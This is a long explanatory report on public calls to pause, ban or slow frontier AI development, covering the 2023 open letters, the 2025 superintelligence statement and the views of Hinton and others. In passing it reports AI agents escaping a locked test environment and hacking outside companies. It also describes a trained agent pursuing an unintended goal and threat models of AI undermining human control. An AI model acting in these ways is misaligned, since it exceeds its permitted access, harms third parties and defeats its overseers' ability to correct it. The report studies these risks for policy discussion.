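# AI developers' calls to halt or slow AI development, and their use as evidence of catastrophic risk

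## Background: who makes these calls and what they can ask for

Since 2023, many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly asked governments and rival companies to pause, ban, limit or slow its development. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies joined them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay calling for a global slowdown. As Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, three competitors quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX also develops AI.

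Manufacturers seldom ask anyone to hold back their own industry, and these companies have gone on building more capable models. Other people cite the developers' alarm as proof that the technology is deadly. A flyer from the campaign group PauseAI quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who said in 2023 that the alarm bells over AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". In the introductory summary of Booth's TIME article *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026), the statement that the people building AI fear a violent acceleration is followed by the question "Should we believe them?"

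People who cite these calls as evidence usually reason that AI's developers want it halted or slowed and know it better than anyone, so advanced AI may well kill most people or permanently end human control. This report calls that conclusion the catastrophe claim and the inference the argument from the builders' alarm. Judging the inference requires knowing what the developers fear, which of them are speaking, and what they have asked for.

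### Frontier models and loss of control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can draft a letter, repair a computer program or answer a question about chemistry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make one. They start with a neural network, a very large set of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. They feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding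 outputs they want and penalising those they don't. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few frontier developers.

Running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. So a government can restrain AI much more easily before a model is trained than afterward.

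Developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour by hand, and they cannot fully predict what training will produce. Alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, can fail in mundane ways. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded both reaching the coin and reaching that spot, and the agent had learned the second goal instead of the intended one.

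Loss of control is far more serious. It means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems. Bengio and colleagues say this would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and have enough access to do harm with it. A serious accident can fall well short of this. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, but people could still intervene. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Experts disagree about whether much worse outcomes are likely. Some find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in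 time.

Much of the worry concerns systems that do not exist yet, such as superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many leading companies have the stated goal of building it within the coming decade, according to a note accompanying a 2025 statement against doing so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted the note in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

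One possible route there is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little or no human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, though people still chose most of the goals. Anthropic thought that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. If it did arrive, the pace of progress would depend on computing power and much less on human effort. The rare misalignment found in present models could also compound as each model built the next, until people lost control, which is how the worry about automated research connects to the catastrophe claim.

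### Five kinds of speaker

The argument that AI developers' alarm is evidence of catastrophic risk relies on developers having knowledge that outsiders lack and a financial reason to keep quiet. The people who have called for restraint differ widely on both counts.

Of the developers who make these calls, company heads have the most inside information and the most power to act on it. They see their companies' unreleased results and can slow their own development without anyone's permission. They also raise money, lobby governments and compete with one another, so their public statements may serve several purposes.

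Current employees are closer to the work than company heads but have less control over it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatures do not show what each person works on or how much they have seen. Amodei also signed, so this group overlaps with the company heads.

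Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, and some have given up good jobs to do so. In February, the Axios newsletter *AI+* (2026) described AI experts who were quitting in protest or going public with grave concerns. Once they leave, their inside knowledge soon goes out of date because the field moves so fast.

Academic pioneers helped create the methods but do not build frontier models. They include Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who chaired the international safety report, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook. They understand how the technology works in general and have no frontier product to sell, but unlike developers, they do not routinely see what is running inside a company.

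Campaigners such as PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute have never built a frontier model. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation behind several open letters, including one in 2015 that asked for research priorities but not a halt. Campaigners' arguments may be good, but they are not evidence that the people building frontier models are alarmed.

Big petitions mix these groups. The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence drew over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The total gives very little indication of how many signatories had ever trained a model.

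### Five questions that fix what a call asks

A credible pause, in the words of Anthropic, must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". That is a good start, but readers of a call need a bit more. Five questions pin most requests down:

- Which activity should stop or slow?
- Above what threshold?
- For how long?
- Whom does it bind?
- On what condition does it end?

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates restrictions on training, post-training and inference. Which of these activities to restrict depends on which models already exist. A ban on new training does nothing about a dangerous model that developers have already trained, so governments would have to control its use. A call can also target research, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

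Thresholds differ widely between proposals. They are usually measured by the number of elementary calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several schemes. One would allow models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and ban them outright above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another would set the threshold for its own international consortium at 10<sup>24</sup>. PauseAI includes expected capability in its threshold, which refers to capabilities beyond those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but it is hard to predict before training.

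A fixed threshold also weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a model that requires ten times the threshold today could be matched by one below the threshold in a little over two years at the low end, or about seven months at the high end.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short pause could be limited to the United States, because most frontier development happens there, whereas a long halt would need global enforcement. The March 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. A single company can stop at once, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change which developer leads. The company expects that it would slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down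 the development of AI?* (2026) names competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

The condition for ending a halt can be a date, a finding or a political decision. A date is easy to check but may arrive before anyone has solved the problems that prompted the halt. "When it is safe" is hard to check, because somebody must decide when that is, and the people who asked for the halt may disagree with the people who want to resume.

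With these questions in hand, it is possible to separate four requests that often go under one name.

A *pause* stops a defined activity for a fixed time or until a stated condition holds. A *prohibition* is a ban with no end date, though it may include conditions for lifting it. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The two can be hard to distinguish when a pause ends on a condition. One way to tell them apart is by what is expected to happen by default. Development is expected to resume after a pause, while a prohibition stays in place unless someone makes the case for lifting it.

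*Pacing* means slowing the advance of capabilities without stopping development. Amodei asks for this in his September essay and adds that "progress will still seem fast".

A call for an *option to slow* asks for the technical and legal means to pause or pace AI development later, not for a slowdown now. The July employees' statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stressed that preparing the means to slow down is different from slowing down today. News reports have sometimes confused the two. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause" in June, but the company had said it would be good for the world to have the option.

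Barnett argues, though, that slowing AI requires largely the same mechanisms as halting it, so someone who opposes a halt has some reason to be wary of even preparing the option. He also thinks that waiting can destroy the option, because once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, it may be impossible to verify that its owners have deleted every copy. On his account, keeping the option open could mean stopping some projects before they finish.

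### What would stop tomorrow?

When the wording of a call is unclear, one practical test helps: if everyone complied tomorrow, what work would stop?

The international regime that Barnett describes would stop training runs above a set size. It would also stop research that raises general AI capabilities or helps people train large models across many small, scattered sites. These bans might leave a frontier researcher with no project. Owners of large clusters of AI chips would have to move them into monitored data centres. Some small or narrow training runs could continue. Existing chatbots would keep running, because the regime permits inference on models that are not catastrophically dangerous, so an office worker might notice very little on the first day.

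The test is harder to apply to pacing, which calls for less progress per month rather than a stop to a whole category of work. Unless the request names a rate and a way to measure it, any developer can claim to be complying already.

Three invented requests show how the test works on shorter texts.

"For the next twelve months, no developer should begin a training run larger than the largest so far." This is a call for a fairly narrow pause. It would stop record-sized runs everywhere for a year, but smaller runs, post-training and research into better methods would continue, so the best model at the end of the year could still be considerably stronger than the best one at the start. Its author gives no reason, and might fear extinction or want companies to have time to improve their security.

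A call can ask for the option to slow AI development later without asking anyone to slow down now, as in "Governments should agree on how to inspect data centres, so that they can slow AI development if they ever need to." Meeting this request would create work for some diplomats and engineers, but AI companies would carry on as before.

One of the three statements is only a warning: "Advanced AI could kill everyone, and world leaders should treat the danger as seriously as nuclear war." This also would not stop any training run. Leaders could comply by funding research or calling a summit, and a developer could sign it and then start training a larger model without contradicting it. Yet it comes closest of the three to claiming that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the only request that would stop any work does not mention danger.

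## The 2023 letters: a six-month pause and a one-sentence warning

The current series of calls to halt or slow AI development began with two short texts in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, which did not call for a halt, but not the March letter.

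### What the March letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

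The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) says that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and was not a ban on AI research. Companies could have kept selling their existing models, and the institute wanted them to spend the pause making those models safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

The letter's threshold was vague because it did not define a model's power, as Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some amount,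 but it did not specify the amount.

During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers speed up regulation. The institute wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Its staff admitted in the FAQs that these measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

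"Pause Giant AI Experiments" leaves unclear when the pause would end. It calls for a six-month pause, but it also says labs should develop powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. If that condition decides when training may resume, six months is only a minimum, and the letter doesn't say who would judge whether the condition had been met.

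The institute gave its reasons as questions. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last question comes near the claim of catastrophic risk, and a reader could support the pause because of the others.

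The letter is also an early example of using AI developers' own alarm as evidence of risk. Its opening sentence says that top AI labs acknowledge profound risks, with notes citing an interview in which Altman admitted to being a little scared and an article in which Hassabis urged caution. The letter later quotes an OpenAI statement that labs might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing used for new models, and adds, "That point is now." These developers had not requested the pause that their words were used to support.

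### Who signed it

According to the FAQs, institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign, so its wording is poor evidence of what any particular signatory thought.

Three company heads stood out among the signatories. Musk ran Tesla, SpaceX and Twitter. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and been its biggest initial donor, then left its board in 2018. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy headed a smaller lab, Conjecture. None of their companies then had a model as capable as GPT-4.

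A few researchers then at DeepMind, a leading lab, signed too. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, though Krakovna was also a co-founder of the institute. Academic pioneers were much better represented. Besides Bengio and Russell, they included Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), and John Hopfield, who invented an early type of neural network. The campaigners who signed included the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Other well-known signatories, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, had no experience of building frontier models.

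Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign the pause letter. Neither did Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, who would not commit to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*). An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure to keep going. The institute may have been right, but it was guessing about the views of people who had declined to sign.

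The number of signatures rose from about 1,100 at the end of March to 27,565 by 5 May. Some early ones were fake. Pirate Wires found Altman's name on the list, and found it there again after the institute had tightened its checks. It also found the rapper Ja Rule's name near the top. The institute said that people had added names maliciously after the letter leaked early, and that it had since verified the names displayed at the top. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk's and Mostaque's signatures were real.

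### What the signatories wanted

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked the signatories why they had signed. They were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote the study for a course, without peer review. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public email addresses, then nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT, because a message from an MIT address was sure to reach the inbox. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories in person, and others filled in a written form. The contributors ranged from retired academics to company heads and lived on five continents, and all of them approved how the study portrayed them.

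Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some did like the idea, including Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience and thought it wise to give everybody a chance to breathe. Others signed a text they thought was wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, objected to both the request and the reasons for it, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

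They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to it. Some hoped to influence developers. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious in a race that none of them could easily leave on its own. Others hoped to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, doubted that a thousand signatures would achieve much, but he had high expectations of regulators. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would have been content with public attention even if the moratorium failed.

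A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They worried about convincing falsehoods, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, badly paid workers who label data, and the power of a few companies. Many of these concerns stemmed from a complaint that developers were releasing systems they did not understand, which Winfield called "just bad engineering". A few contributors did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 and thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

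Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Apart from one former Microsoft executive, they interviewed only people who had signed, so the study largely leaves out people who shared the worry but disliked the remedy. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. The method also favoured academics, especially those at MIT, and none of the study's named contributors is one of the three DeepMind signatories.

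Such a sample can't show what share of the 27,565 signatories feared extinction, and the study has almost no bearing on what frontier developers believed. But the interviews include more than enough clear cases to establish that people could sign the letter without believing in catastrophe.

### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It calls reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. In it the center explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to make widely known how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously, so the list of signatories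 was a large part of the statement's purpose.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, also signed. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton had recently left Google to speak more freely about AI's risks. Bill Gates, who had decided not to sign the March letter, signed this one.

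The Center for AI Safety noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. It also said it had verified every signatory by email or personal contact, a worthwhile precaution given that fake signatures had appeared on the pause letter in March.

This statement specifies no activity to stop, no threshold, no duration and no party who must act. Fortune remarked at the time that, unlike the March letter, it set out no specific goals. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was slightly more specific in the press release. He wanted guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but he did not ask any lab to halt.

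The statement expresses a belief that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't specify how likely extinction is. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

Bengio, Russell, Barto and Mostaque signed both texts. Barto's case is a reason for caution about the interviews. In April he told Struckman and Kupiec that systems might pursue something other than what people really wanted, and that civil engineers would never let the public try out a new kind of bridge. On their own, these engineering worries might suggest that he had no fear of extinction, but a month later he signed the one-sentence warning about it.

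### How people run the two together

Both texts were open letters from non-profit organisations, published ten weeks apart, and several famous people signed both, so later writers have understandably conflated them. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, calls them jointly "The Pause letters" and describes company heads as signing them, but the heads of the leading labs signed only the May letter, which did not mention a pause. Gizmodo overstated the May letter, a single sentence about priorities, when it described the signatories as "pleading with society to stop their technology from destroying the world".

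The people who asked for a pause in 2023 were mostly outside the frontier labs, and often had fears other than extinction. The heads of those labs warned of extinction that year without asking for any specific action. Neither text supports the story that comes from combining them, in which the heads of the leading AI companies were so afraid of extinction that they asked for a pause.

As evidence of developers' alarm in 2023, the May statement is better cited alone. Its signatories had direct knowledge of frontier models and explicitly addressed extinction, so readers don't have to infer their fears from a request to stop work. The March letter is better known as a call for a halt, but it is weaker evidence of what developers believed.

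### What critics said, and the replies

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers the institute had cited. The first reference in the March letter is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

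They mainly charged that the institute had directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harm that companies were already doing: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. They also argued that calling a program a mind shifts responsibility from the people who built it to the program itself. Instead of a pause, they wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and holding them accountable for what their systems produce. They also wanted the people whom AI affects most, such as content moderators and artists, to have a say.

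The Future of Life Institute answered that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among its own concerns and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for controls on autonomous weapons. Hendrycks made the same argument in May, urging governments to deal with misinformation and malicious use as well as threats to human existence.

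The reply is partly fair, but the critics were right about the main request. A halt to training beyond GPT-4 would not have helped an artist whose work was already in a training set, or a moderator already reading violent text for low pay. Whether warnings about extinction draw public attention away from such people is a separate, empirical question.

The critics described the people who signed less accurately. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had joined a longtermist organisation, but many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed because of present harms. Winfield and Reiner, for example, had concerns that matched the critics' own statement. Winfield was angry about the treatment of outsourced content moderators, and Reiner feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most states.

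Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in more detail in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They agreed that AI posed real risks to do with misinformation, work and safety, but argued that the institute had picked the wrong risk in each area.

The institute feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that writing propaganda is easy and spreading it is the hard part. They worried more about people trusting wrong answers, and cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool. On work, they doubted that a model's success in exams written for people showed much about its usefulness in a job, and they expected AI to shift power from workers to companies before it replaced the workers. They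 were also more concerned about ordinary security flaws than about loss of control. A hacked AI assistant could leak personal data or shut down other systems, and models were already vulnerable.

Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that containment might work for nuclear weapons but was a poor fit for AI. Language models cost far less to build, the know-how had spread widely, and a model in the same class as GPT-3, which had been released three years earlier, could already run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred to regulate AI through product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

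The institute conceded in its FAQs that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match the best humans, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it were right. It could also answer the objection about containment, because it had asked labs to stop only the largest new training runs, which need so many chips that they are much easier to find than models on laptops. The doubts about usefulness were reasonable for GPT-4 but have not held up for later models, since Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about security flaws did not depend on a forecast, because they were describing attacks that already worked in 2023.

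Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who ran the company Landing AI, opposed the moratorium for another reason. On Twitter, he called it a "terrible idea" because advanced AI was already helping people in education, health care and food. He added that only governments could enforce a halt, and that governments set a bad precedent when they stop technologies they don't understand. The institute had asked for government action as a fallback, but it hadn't explained how officials would check compliance.

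The May statement met similar resistance. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, not the technology itself. A commentary in Fortune (2023) warned of a growing moral panic, which seldom leads to good policy. The press release contains no direct answer to either point, though Hendrycks could reply that the danger from people who control AI does not rule out a danger from AI itself.

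### No pause, and a new company

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Amodei has since written that a pause made little sense in 2023. Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If that was accurate, OpenAI, whose model set the letter's threshold, could have partly met the request without changing its plans.

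The letter worked better for signatories who had mainly wanted attention. According to the institute, UNESCO used it to press member states for faster progress on AI ethics. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the May statement by saying his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

Musk, meanwhile, had become a competitor. According to IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023), a Nevada business filing lists him as a director of X.AI Corporation and gives its founding date as 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* cited a report that he had also bought thousands of costly processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter.

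The company, by then called xAI, launched publicly in July. Fortune (2023) reported that Hendrycks was listed as an adviser on its website. Two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the May statement. Musk's stated aims were to "understand the universe" and to prevent human extinction, according to another article in Fortune (2023).

None of this breached the letter's terms, which allowed anyone to found a company and train models up to the level of GPT-4. A newcomer would need time to reach that level. But the institute had also asked labs to step back from a "dangerous race", and Musk joined it less than four months into the six-month pause he had endorsed.

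## Calls to ban superintelligence or to stop altogether

In October 2025, two and a half years after calling for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute called for an open-ended ban on superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the theory of AI risk, want governments to go further and halt frontier AI development worldwide. Very few of the people behind either request build frontier models.

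### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is a single 30-word sentence. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supports building it. TIME reported that the organisers kept the text short to attract a wide range of people. They launched it because they believed superintelligence could arrive in as little as one to two years.

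The sentence leaves a lot open on the five questions. The institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence but set no threshold, such as an amount of computing, at which a project would start to count. It named no country or company that must comply, so the ban presumably covers everyone. It set two conditions for ending the ban rather than a date, but did not say who would judge whether they are met. That judge would have to decide whether scientists employed by AI companies count towards a consensus, and which country's public must agree. The institute released a US poll with the statement but did not say what result would count as strong support.

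Under the prohibition, companies could still sell their existing models and train new ones that fall short of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute said the signatories were not asking for slower AI development and wanted "controllable AI tools" for problems in health, energy and education. Russell, who signed, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a mild description of a text that calls for a "prohibition". OpenAI, which Altman has called a "superintelligence research company", would have to stop pursuing its main goal until other people agreed to let it continue.

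How much work a ban would stop immediately depends on how close superintelligence is. Mowshowitz, who also signed, noted on his blog, thezvi, that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence for years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in the meantime, but if the organisers were right, it would soon reach the largest training runs. People who signed the statement could therefore disagree about whether it would stop any work that year.

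Signatories could also have different reasons for signing. A note above the statement lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained in his accompanying message about companies that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, while Russell wrote about extinction. A signature shows that somebody opposes a rush to superintelligence, but a further comment like Russell's is needed to show that they accept the catastrophe claim.

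### Who signed it

The number of signatures depends on when it was counted. TIME reported more than 700 on the first day, while Nolan (2025) reported over 1,000 in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, a newsletter from the end of that month, gives almost 65,000. The statement's own page has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another page on the Future of Life Institute website shows 134,015.

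None of these totals separates AI researchers from everyone else. Dozens of professors signed at the start, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), but not all professors work on AI. The best-known AI scientists on the list are Hinton, Bengio and Russell. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names two signatories from China, Zhang Yaqin and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Many other prominent signatories, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, have no technical background in AI.

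Very few employees of frontier developers signed on the first day. TIME found one current OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, while SiliconANGLE counted two current employees, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. By the end of October, the institute listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without giving numbers or saying whether all of them still worked there. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign.

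Few employees signed, but others may have been worried too, since signing meant telling the public that their employer's stated goal should be illegal. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, thought many people already held these beliefs but did not feel free to voice them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembered hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let them build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Still, employees' silence does not show that they were worried, and in October 2025 the statement gave outsiders only a couple of confirmed cases of frontier developers who wanted a ban.

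In July 2026 Gao compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, Axios reported. The argument from the builders' alarm depends on people like him, who work at a frontier developer, fear for human survival and ask for restraint.

Many of the outsiders' signatures add less to that argument than they seem to. If someone signed because developers are worried, counting the signature as further evidence counts the developers' worry twice. Russell defended the statement by saying that AI, "according to its developers, has a significant chance to cause human extinction", though he also has his own reasons, which he has set out at length elsewhere. Mark Beall, another signatory, wrote that prudence demands listening when AI researchers warn of extinction.

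### What Geoffrey Hinton asks for

Hinton helped develop the methods used to train neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He did not sign the March 2023 pause letter. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told CNN this was because Chinese developers would carry on if American ones stopped. Later that month he signed the one-sentence warning about extinction, and his name comes first on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

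In September 2026 Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that Amodei's call for a slowdown was sensible. He said that most experts expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, that nobody knew whether people could keep such systems under control, and that it would be foolish to build them until somebody solved that problem (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

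Hinton does not want to stop AI in general. In an interview on 6 October 2026, he said that development would not stop and that people should not refuse to use AI because of its risks, since it was already too valuable in science, medicine and education. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, he wanted regulators to treat a frontier model like a new drug, requiring its developer to submit evidence of safety to independent assessors before release. He thought governments might have only a year or two to set this up.

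Requiring approval before release does not address the damage a model can do while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026. In a letter about this risk that Hinton signed on 13 October, he and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record when containment fails, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The letter asks for oversight, and a company that met the standards could keep training larger models.

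Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% risk that AI will wipe out humanity within the next few decades, as Constantin noted. At a question-and-answer session with the evaluation group METR in June 2024, he said his own estimate was above 50% and that he gave the lower figure to account for other people's opinions. In September 2026 he was vaguer, saying the honest range was well above 1% and well below 99%, and that experts were going on instinct.

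Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized the 10% to 20% figure that same month as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in October that he had not been predicting anything specific, and that people would not board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. This supports caution, which requires only that the risk be too large to ignore, but Hinton also concedes part of Huang's complaint. Anyone who quotes his figure as a scientific measurement is claiming more for it than he does.

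By November 2026 he openly doubted whether AI should have been developed at all, and TechRadar used his remark as a headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. But he did not ask people to give AI up. His requests that autumn were for slower development, approval before release and containment.

### What Yoshua Bengio asks for

Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, the extinction warning of May 2023, the October 2025 statement and the October 2026 letter on containment. Unlike Hinton, he was willing from the start to ask for a halt to the largest training runs.

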